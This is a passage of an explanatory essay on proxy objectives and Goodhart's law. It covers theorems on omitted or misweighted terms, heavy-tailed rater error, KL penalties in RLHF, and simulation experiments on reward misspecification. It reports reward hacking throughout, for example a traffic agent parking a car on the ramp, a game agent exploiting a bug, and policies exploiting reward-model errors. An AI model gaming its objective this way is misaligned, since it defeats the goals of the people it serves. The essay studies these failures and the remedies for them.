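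We can separate the substitution effect from the income effect by taking away just enough of the agent's hours to bring it back to its old utility. With square-root utilities and 9 items an hour, the agent needs only 20 hours to reach its old total of 14.1. It would spend 18 of them on items and 2 on inspections, so the substitution effect cuts inspections from 50 to 2. Giving back the other 80 hours raises inspections to 10, which is the income effect.

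| Elasticity s | Inspections at 1 item an hour | After the substitution effect | After the income effect as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 33 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 10 |

Here the substitution effect always reduces inspections and the income effect always increases them. At s = 1 they cancel exactly. Extra hours with no change in speed have only an income effect, so they did no harm in the earlier examples. In general, income effects can be negative, as when people buy less of a cheap food after a pay rise. The proof about effort rules this out for an agent that adds up separate terms with diminishing returns and draws on one shared budget.

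### Finding new options

A new option can change the agent's behaviour without making any of its existing activities more efficient. Suppose an agent with equal weights can choose between (6, 6) and (8, 3). A linear agent takes (6, 6), which has a utility of 12 rather than 11. An agent that adds square roots also takes (6, 6), for a utility of 4.90 rather than 4.56. If both agents then discover a way to get (20, 0), the linear agent switches to it, but the square-root agent keeps (6, 6) because √20 is only 4.47. The square-root agent would switch to (30, 0), which has a utility of 5.48.

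The next table gives the score that a new option must exceed on the first goal before the agent will accept a score of 4, 1 or 0 on the second. It assumes that the agent's best existing option is (6, 6).

| Agent | Second goal falls to 4 | Falls to 1 | Falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Square roots (s = 2) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 24 |
| Logarithms (s = 1) | 9 | 36 | never |
| s = 1/2 | 12 | never | never |

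The logarithmic agent never accepts a zero, but it would let the second goal fall to 0.001 for a first score above 36,000. The agent with s = 1/2 has a floor above zero. Its utility is −1/(first score) − 1/(second score), which is −1/3 at (6, 6). At a second score of 3, the second term alone is −1/3, and the first term is negative for any finite first score, so the agent would never trade (6, 6) for a second score of 3 or less. But the floor depends on the weights, and it drops to about 0.06 if the first goal has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01.

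Floors matter most for new options because nobody can list those options in advance. An engineer who expects machines to get nine times faster can work out what the agent will do with them. Arbital points out that advanced agents search larger spaces of solutions than people do, and concludes that people can't safely check an objective by imagining every strategy that might satisfy it. A floor holds no matter what the agent finds, as long as the old option that sets it remains available.

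A discovery can also help every goal. If the workshop agent thinks of a machine that checks its own blade guard, it may go from (6, 6) to (9, 8), and every agent in the table would accept that change. The effect of a gain in capability depends on whether the most attractive new options help all the goals or only some of them.

Better search has similar effects even when the options stay the same. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, represent limited capability with an agent that chooses its policies at random, but with odds that favour higher rewards. The agent maximises

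λ × (expected reward) − (divergence from a baseline)

where the baseline is a set of odds that uses no knowledge of the situation and λ measures how hard the agent optimises. Suppose the baseline gives (6, 6) and (20, 0) an even chance, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. With λ at zero, the second goal gets 3 on average. It gets 1.9 when λ is 0.1 and 0.1 when λ is 0.5. No option has appeared or disappeared, and the agent has only become better at picking the one with the higher total.

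Marklund and colleagues mainly study objectives that are wrong in some way. They prove conditions under which a fully capable agent with such an objective causes a catastrophe. They also prove Goldilocks' Law, which holds that for any limit on how much information an objective can contain about the designer's wishes, however low, there is an objective within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the baseline. The theorem requires only that some of the equally good baseline policies might turn out better than others. It shows that a useful amount of optimisation exists, but designers would still have to find it.

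### Which gains threaten a goal

A goal is in danger when the agent gets better at serving other goals and readily swaps one goal for another. If the workshop agent becomes nine times faster at both activities, it does 450 inspections instead of 50, whatever the elasticity. It divides its hours as before, because only the ratio of the two speeds affects that division. If it gets faster at inspections alone, it does more of them at every elasticity, but when s is above 1 it also produces fewer items.

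Real gains in capability usually raise both an agent's speed and its resources. With square roots and 9 items an hour, the agent would need 500 hours instead of 100 to get back to 50 inspections. An agent whose speed at one goal grows faster than its resources can therefore do less for the other goal, even though it has more resources than before. If s is 1 or less, the gain in speed does not reduce inspections.

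The source of the diminishing returns also matters. In Wang and Huang's model, they come from the work itself, because each further unit of effort improves quality by less, while the agent's objective is linear in quality. Pinter likewise notes that the logarithm in the agent's score could reflect a technical limit, with each further unit of apparent success needing more computing capacity. While the technology is fixed, the agent makes the same choice whether returns diminish in the work or in the utility function, but a gain in capability can remove a technical limit and the diminishing returns it caused.

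Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between making items, worth 1 each, and doing inspections, which take an hour and are worth 1.5 each. Its machines make 2 items an hour for 50 hours, then overheat and slow down to 1. The agent produces for 50 hours and inspects for the other 50, for a total of 175. It then installs a cooling system that keeps the machines at 2 items an hour, so it produces for all 100 hours, does no inspections and reaches a total of 200. The agent had inspected only because overheating made further production worth less than inspection, and it gained 25 by fixing the overheating.

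## Objectives that leave out, misweigh or mismeasure something

Whether the workshop's owner also gained from the cooling system depends on how closely the agent's objective matches the owner's true utility. An objective can leave out something the owner values, give it the wrong weight or measure it inaccurately.

### Goals the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with a list of attributes. People's true utility rises with every attribute. A cost function, which represents limited time, money and attention, also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if its cost is no more than zero and no attribute is below its minimum. The agent's proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent changes the world in small steps, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible level.

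If the world settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there (Theorem 1). The proof starts by assuming that a missing attribute, such as well-being, ends up above its minimum.

1. The agent could lower well-being a little. This would reduce the cost and leave the proxy score unchanged.
2. Since the cost function has no jumps, the agent could then raise revenue, which is in the proxy, by a small amount and stay within the limit.
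3. The proxy score would now be higher than in the supposed final state, so the agent would not have settled there.

The proof never mentions true utility, so the theorem alone cannot tell us whether the final state is a bad one.

In the recommender system from the opening section, true utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This reaches the limit and gives a true utility of 16. The maximum is 20, with every attribute at 5. The table shows what happens if the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, no attribute can go below zero, and the system raises both proxy attributes equally while lowering the other two equally.

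| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works perfectly at first, and a designer who stopped watching at 20 would be very pleased with it. By the end, the agent is giving up the last whole unit of both diversity and well-being to gain 0.07 more of each attribute the proxy includes.

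Final utility is 10 if the proxy includes one attribute, 14.1 if it includes two and 17.3 if it includes three. A proxy that omitted only well-being would therefore leave people better off than at the start, although well-being would still fall to zero.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. For every level of true utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must either break the cost limit or push true utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will push true utility down to any level we choose, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

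The recommender cannot illustrate unlimited harm. Its squares increase only above zero, so negative diversity would use up the budget just as positive diversity does, and the agent would stop at zero anyway. An example from the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works better. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the cost limit is

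2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If beauty cannot go below 0, the agent ends with happiness and true utility both at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only slightly, to 4.32, and true utility drops to −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness again hardly changes, and true utility drops to −95.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds when each attribute gives diminishing returns in true utility for the resources it uses. The diminishing returns that protected goals in earlier sections were in the agent's own utility function. When only people's utility has them, they make the problem worse, because the agent keeps adding to things that people already have plenty of.

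### Why the minimum is bad

Neth sets out the case against proxies as a short argument. Maximising a proxy drives every attribute it leaves out to its minimum, and it is bad for all of them to be at their minimum, so maximising a proxy is bad. The first premise comes from Theorem 1. Neth asks what justifies the second, and he thinks compactness is the wrong answer for two reasons.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it only determines what would happen if the minimums were low enough. Suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 2 and that beauty cannot go below 0. Maximising happiness then raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. If both start at 3, maximising happiness leads to the same final state, but true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the second goes badly.

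The compactness condition is also too strong, since it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Every state that satisfies the cost limit reaches any utility level below that bound, so the set of states that must be compact stretches downwards without end. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states in the same order, and the agent behaves as before. Starting from (3, 3), people still end up in a state they like less, yet compactness no longer holds.

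Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing attribute is above its minimum. Combined with Theorem 1, it implies that maximising the proxy never gives the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now.

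Both conditions fit the happiness example. Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts, because the best state has both attributes at 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where proxy optimisation does harm, and fails at (2, 2), where proxy optimisation helps.

The recommender example shows that Actual Balance is a stronger condition than necessary. With diversity at zero and the other three attributes at 5.77, the total is 17.3, which is above the starting total of 16. Setting well-being to zero instead gives the same total. Actual Balance therefore fails, even though the agent does leave people worse off, with a total of 14.1. By Theorem 1, *all* the missing attributes end at their minimum, so it is enough to compare the starting state with states in which all of them are at their minimum. The best such state in the recommender example has a total of 14.1, which is below 16, so this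 weaker condition correctly implies that people end up worse off.

Neth also measures the loss from maximising a proxy. For the recommender, the best feasible total minus the proxy's final total is 5.9, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 to find out what people value and maximise that instead. The starting total minus the final total is 1.9, which is the loss compared with leaving the system switched off. Both figures describe the end of the process. The theorems don't establish how soon the harm arrives, and the designers might change the proxy or stop in time, as a later section discusses.

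### Improvements that cost nothing

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, raising any attribute always raises the cost. A reader commenting on Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) objected that this leaves no room for free improvements. Someone who sleeps on the floor for no particular reason could sleep in bed instead and be better off in every way, and two countries that negotiate their way out of a war can both gain. Another reader replied that every real improvement uses some resources, if only for computation. The first answered that this reading is possible but is not what most people would imagine when they read Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper.

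I think the objection is half right, if we may put it in the model's own terms: a state can have budget to spare.

In Neth's example, the agent can go from (2, 2) to (3, 3) without giving up anything, so the model allows changes that improve everything until the slack runs out.

The model excludes cases where a missing attribute helps to produce an attribute that the proxy includes. If unhappy users leave the platform, revenue depends on some amount of well-being, and an agent that maximises revenue will preserve that amount. Theorem 1 fails here because lowering well-being no longer frees anything that could raise revenue. But if the agent found a way to keep unhappy users watching, it would no longer have a reason to preserve their well-being.

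### Workers and unmeasured tasks

Economists have a similar theory about people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factories that pay by the piece have the same problem if workers make more pieces of lower quality or wear out the machines.

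Their simplest model concerns a homeowner and a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor ignores the unmeasured side completely. The contractor finds an hour spent on measured work as tiring as an hour spent on unmeasured work, and is happy to work a certain number of hours without extra pay.

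Under these assumptions, even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the contractor devote all their attention to it, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality drives all attention away from it and also reduces the total hours worked. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. Therefore, among contracts whose pay is a linear function of measured performance, the best one has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

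Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in how firms employ and pay people. Studies of electronics companies had found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used outside representatives. In fast food, franchise holders paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, franchise holders have a reason to protect the long-term value of their restaurants because they own it, whereas a manager on commission might sacrifice it. This evidence is indirect, since franchise holders and managers may differ in other ways too.

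The fixed wage works because the contractor is willing to do a decent job without a bonus. A program whose only objective is the proxy lacks that willingness, so removing the reward for punctuality would leave it indifferent between doing a good job, a bad job and no job at all.

### Goals with the wrong weight

Theorem 1 does not cover a proxy that includes everything but weights some of it wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the outcome.

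Their example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate step with a reward of −1, but each attempt has only a small probability of success. From the step it can move to the goal, which has a large reward, and then it returns to the waiting state. It can also stay in the waiting state or on the step indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. The best the agent can do is repeat the full cycle, which takes 102 turns on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a turn. Now suppose the designers give the step a proxy reward of 5 instead of −1, knowing that it leads to the goal. A cycle then earns 105 in proxy reward, or about 1.03 a turn, but an agent that stays on the step earns 5 a turn. The agent therefore goes to the step and stays there, earning a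 true reward of −1 a turn, the lowest possible.

A much smaller reward would have done the same damage. If the step has a proxy reward of r, the agent prefers to stay there when

r > (r + 100) / 102

which means when r is above 0.99. A reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, is enough. If attempts succeeded only once in 10,000 turns, the threshold would be about 0.01.

The average reward is a weighted sum of the shares of turns the agent spends in each state, with each state's reward as its weight. The agent can spend all its turns on the step but fewer than 1% at the goal. An error of 1 in the step's weight can therefore change the average by 1, while the same error in the goal's weight changes it by less than 0.01. Designers who judge an error in the step's weight by comparing it with the goal's reward will badly underestimate its effect.

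This failure also depends on the agent's capability. An agent that couldn't stay on the step would still reach the goal repeatedly while following the faulty proxy, and nobody would notice a problem. Once it learned to stay, it would abandon the goal, even with the same weights.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that confuse *reward*, what a state is worth in itself, with *value*, which also counts what it leads to. They consider any proxy equivalent to

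(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. For any β above zero, the agent stays on the step for ever if the goal's reward is large enough and the step is hard enough to reach. When β is 10%, it is sufficient for the goal to be worth more than 900 and for attempts to succeed less than one time in 30.

Such confusion can easily arise when a program learns rewards from people's choices. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A common training method assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour only by the rewards inside the clips. If people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to, the method can treat a means as rewarding in itself because of the end it serves. In the extreme case where every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the learned reward is the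 value, apart from a constant.

The theorem about staying on the step applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a poorly rewarded state on the way to them is easy to revisit. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key instead of going on to finish the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist may repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

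### Goals measured with error

An objective can have the right terms and the right weights and still fail because the measurements are wrong. Suppose a company has an AI write a huge number of research proposals and keeps those that a human rater scores highly. Let V be a proposal's true value and X the rater's error, so that the score is

U = V + X

Thomas and Kwa study how the average value of the passing proposals changes as the company keeps raising the pass mark. The change depends mainly on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and light otherwise.

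Normally distributed errors have light tails, meaning that larger errors quickly become much less likely. An outcome at least 4 standard deviations above the average has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. Suppose value V and error X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 6 is then about 8,100 times as likely to come from 3 points of value and 3 of error as from 6 points of error alone. High scores contain some of each, so proposals keep getting better as selection gets stricter.

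When value and error both have heavy tails, a high score is more likely to come from one very large term than from two moderately large ones. If the probability densities of V and X are both proportional to e^(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come from 100 points of error alone as from 50 points each of value and error. Value alone is as likely a source as error alone, so the proposals that pass get their scores almost entirely from one or the other, with equal probability. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, nearly all of them get their scores from error.

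The geometry is the same as for frontiers between goals. If we plot value against error, equally improbable combinations form a curve. In the normal case the curve bows outward, so selecting for a high total leads to a mixture of value and error. In the heavy-tailed case it bows inward, so the same selection leads to an extreme.

Thomas and Kwa turned this into two theorems, with proofs in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). Both assume that value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and its tail is heavier than the value's by more than a factor proportional to the score, then

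average of V among proposals with U ≥ t → average of V among all proposals

as the pass mark t grows. All that selection has bought is error. But if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and there is no upper limit on value, the average value of the proposals that pass grows without limit.

A limit can be far off, as an invented example shows. The proposals' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater scores each proposal at its true value, but mistakenly adds 100 points to one in 10,000.

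| Pass mark | Average true value of proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 103 | 3.3 |

At a pass mark of 5, the mistakes outnumber the good proposals by about 350 to 1. Above 100, only proposals with the mistake can realistically pass, so the mark starts to distinguish between good and bad ones again. The error is light-tailed because it has a maximum size, so the theorem's guarantee of ever-higher value holds, but this is little help to a company whose pass mark is 5. With heavy-tailed errors, even this late recovery may not come, because there are always rarer and larger mistakes that can dominate the proposals that pass.

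Thomas and Kwa call the failure "catastrophic". A commenter on their post objected that ending up no better than average is hardly a catastrophe. They replied that they use the word by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. As long as value and error are independent, selecting for a high score cannot make the average value worse than it was without selection. Thomas and Kwa added that an average outcome might itself be terrible if a very powerful system chose at random.

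### When errors depend on value

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledge. Ambitious proposals probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge. Another commenter pointed out that a proxy often works in ordinary conditions and fails elsewhere, as smiles do in Arbital's examples. A proposal written to manipulate its reader biases the reader's judgement rather than just adding random noise to it.

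Light tails offer much less protection when the error is not independent of V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The rater is right on average about proposals of every value. If errors of that size affected all proposals equally, each further point of score would bring 0.2 points of value. But here the best proposals get no lucky errors, so very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre ones. The paper gives the limit of the average value as 0 as the required score rises, but it is actually 1, because among the proposals subject to error, those with higher value still need less luck to pass. With either limit, the benefit of selection stops growing.

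If the errors instead affected only proposals with values between −2 and −1, the proposals that cleared a high enough pass mark would be worth about −1. Choosing at random would give a better result, because the average proposal is worth 0.

### Penalties for changing a model's behaviour

Kwa and colleagues also apply the theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Since the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is based on *KL divergence*. If P(x) is the new model's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the original model's, the divergence is

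sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the two models behave identically, and developers hope that keeping it small will limit the language model to outputs that the reward model scores reliably.

This hope can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training makes the answer appear one time in a thousand, the average score rises by 10. The divergence is only about 0.013, because the other 999 answers in a thousand are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some version of the model has an average score as high as we like and a divergence as close to zero as we like. If true value is light-tailed, that version is hardly more useful than the original.

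When the scores are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in the average score. If value and error are also independent and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring model reach any level of true value. The heavy-tailed result shows only that bad high-scoring models exist, and whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models work with) and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used a method for finding adversarial inputs to search for text that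 Starling would score unusually highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. It would also have increased the divergence by 13.35, because the chat model would almost never write that text.

This is reasonable evidence that these two models did not have the heavy-tailed problem, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that training hard against a reward model eventually reduces true performance, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that answers which exploit the reward model's mistakes tend to be worse.

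## Experiments with trained agents in simulations

The agents in the earlier examples nearly always find their best plan, but trained programs often do not, so we need experiments to find out whether they sacrifice goals as they become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of varying capability on flawed proxy rewards and measured the true reward, which the agents never saw.

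### Four simulations and nine proxies

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few of the cars on a busy road, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. In the pandemic simulation, it tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last simulation is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

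Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these simulations. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks, which increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The table shows what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type of flaw | Did true reward fall? | Was the shift sudden? |
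|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Substituted term | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Limited area | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Wrong weight | No | No |
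| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Missing term | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Substituted term | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Substituted term | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, the agent began to behave quite differently at a threshold size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, after sudden changes in physics such as water freezing.

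### The parked car and other cases

In the clearest example, a car has to join a highway from a ramp. People want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks left the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

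Although this proxy has a substituted term, the result is min-maxing. Average speed is a weighted sum with one equally weighted term per car. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 90 km/h. If it parks, the other 20 travel at 100 km/h and the average is 95.2 km/h. The agent gives up one term completely because the small gains in the other 20 add up to more than the loss.

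Minimising total commute time would rule out this trade. At 90 km/h, every car covers a kilometre in 40 seconds. With the ramp car parked, 20 cars take 36 seconds and one never finishes. Since travel time is distance divided by speed, minimising the total means maximising a sum of terms of the form −1/speed. This is the utility function with an elasticity of 1/2 from the section on capability, under which no goal falls to zero. Using speed as the proxy for commute time removed the diminishing returns that would have kept every car moving.

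A network of any size can stop a car, so the larger ones were probably better at finding the option with the highest total, rather than having an option the smaller ones lacked.

In the pandemic simulation, agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier. They kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which served public health and the economy. Somebody who cared only about those two goals would prefer the larger network's policy. But people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of infection, and the proxy did not count this political cost. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections, so the proxy leaves out a major term.

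The glucose results also depend on whose goals define the true reward. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and agents with larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on a poor patient who wants the cheapest treatment. They put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

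Greater capability helped in one of the Riverraid tests. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which gave them a high proxy reward.

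### Wrong weights compared with missing terms

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. This suggests that including every goal gives some protection even when the weights are wrong. However, if the type of flaw made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the proxies with wrong weights would still occur by chance about one time in six. The nine proxies also share four simulations, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves.

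The types of flaw also overlap, because leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A pandemic proxy that slightly undervalues health is nearly correct, while one that undervalues it a millionfold practically leaves it out. The three proxies with wrong weights may have been harmless only because their weights were not wrong enough. With linear terms, as the workshop showed, an error in a weight may have no effect until it crosses a threshold, and then change the outcome completely.

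One of these three, the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, did no harm as networks grew but did harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If we count this result, two of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm under at least one measure of capability.

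A benchmark in the same paper complicates the count further. One author labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. For the merging road with a wrong weight, seven of the ten policies were problematic. The proxy reward with that weight seems to be the one that penalises acceleration too little, which the main results list as harmless. Both results could be right, since a policy can do badly at every network size without getting worse as the network grows.

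Pan and colleagues also gave agents more precise control in the traffic simulation and more frequent infection testing in the pandemic simulation. In both cases the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell, though only slightly in the pandemic. This is harder to explain as min-maxing, because the agents gained almost nothing in return for what they gave up. Several policies may have had nearly equal proxy rewards, and the more capable agents may have happened to settle on ones with lower true rewards.

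### Why optimisation can help at first and then do harm

The Riverraid agent's true reward rose and then fell during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this with the geometry from the section on extremes, in which the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and the expected reward is linear.

The workshop can illustrate the explanation. The agent's proxy is still 2 × items + 1 × inspections, but the owner's true utility is 1 × items + 2 × inspections. The agent has unlimited material and can make one item or do one inspection per hour. It starts with all 100 hours idle and always changes its plan in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

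1. While some hours are idle, the agent can increase both activities. It adds two items for every inspection, until it reaches 66.7 items and 33.3 inspections. True utility rises from 0 to 133.3.
2. The agent has now run out of hours and can raise the proxy only by replacing inspections with items. It continues until it makes 100 items and does no inspections. The proxy rises from 166.7 to 200, while true utility falls from 133.3 to 100.

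In a larger problem the agent meets many limits of this kind and changes direction at each one. Any new direction may lower the true reward. Each new direction also yields less proxy reward than the last for the same change in behaviour, so later steps tend to be riskier than earlier ones.

The same example shows that a wrong weight can be harmless. If the owner valued an inspection at 0.9 of an item, true utility would rise from 96.7 to 100 in the second step. The proxy's weights would still be wrong, but the agent and the owner would prefer the same corner.

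*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measured how often true reward rose and then fell as agents optimised a proxy harder in small artificial problems, such as moving around a grid or choosing branches of a tree. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another randomly chosen reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, and did so less often when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled problems and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real applications. The agents calculated their policies directly rather than learning them with neural networks, so the experiment varied how hard they optimised but none of their other abilities.

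The paper also tested a rule for stopping before true reward can fall, given a limit on how far the proxy may differ from it. The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem.

The geometry also allows the best policy to change suddenly. In one small example from the paper, it jumps from one corner to another as the proxy moves further from the true reward. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the networks grew while the proxy stayed the same. Their phase transitions therefore resemble the workshop agent abandoning inspections once its production speed passed 3 items an hour, and are not direct examples of the jump between corners.

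Such shifts are hard to predict from earlier results, so Pan and colleagues tested ways to detect them by comparing each new policy's actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. A method that averaged the differences in actions did so 88.9% of the time on a road with a bottleneck, but only 45.2% of the time in the pandemic simulation. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

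### Later work with the same simulations

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of network size. Researchers have mostly used the simulations to try out remedies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) kept the networks at a fixed size and compared each trained agent with a base policy that imitates ordinary behaviour, such as human driving. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

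The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The penalty discourages behaviour that would be rare under the base policy. The figures for the penalty are from its best version.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
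| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In all three simulations, optimising the proxy alone left people far worse off than ordinary behaviour would have. The traffic agent again parked its car on the ramp. These results confirm that the failures can be severe, but they provide little evidence of how common the failures are, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied.

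Their glucose test also reverses the one by Pan and colleagues, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first. An agent that pursued health spent too much, and one that pursued savings harmed the patient's health.

Liu and colleagues used these simulations to train agents against the least favourable true reward that still correlates with the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same simulations to correct proxies with people's judgements of which behaviour is better. They attribute many failures to people misjudging how small rewards add up. In a racing game, for example, an agent may collect points by circling through the same checkpoints for ever, much like the agent in the last section that stayed on the step before its goal.

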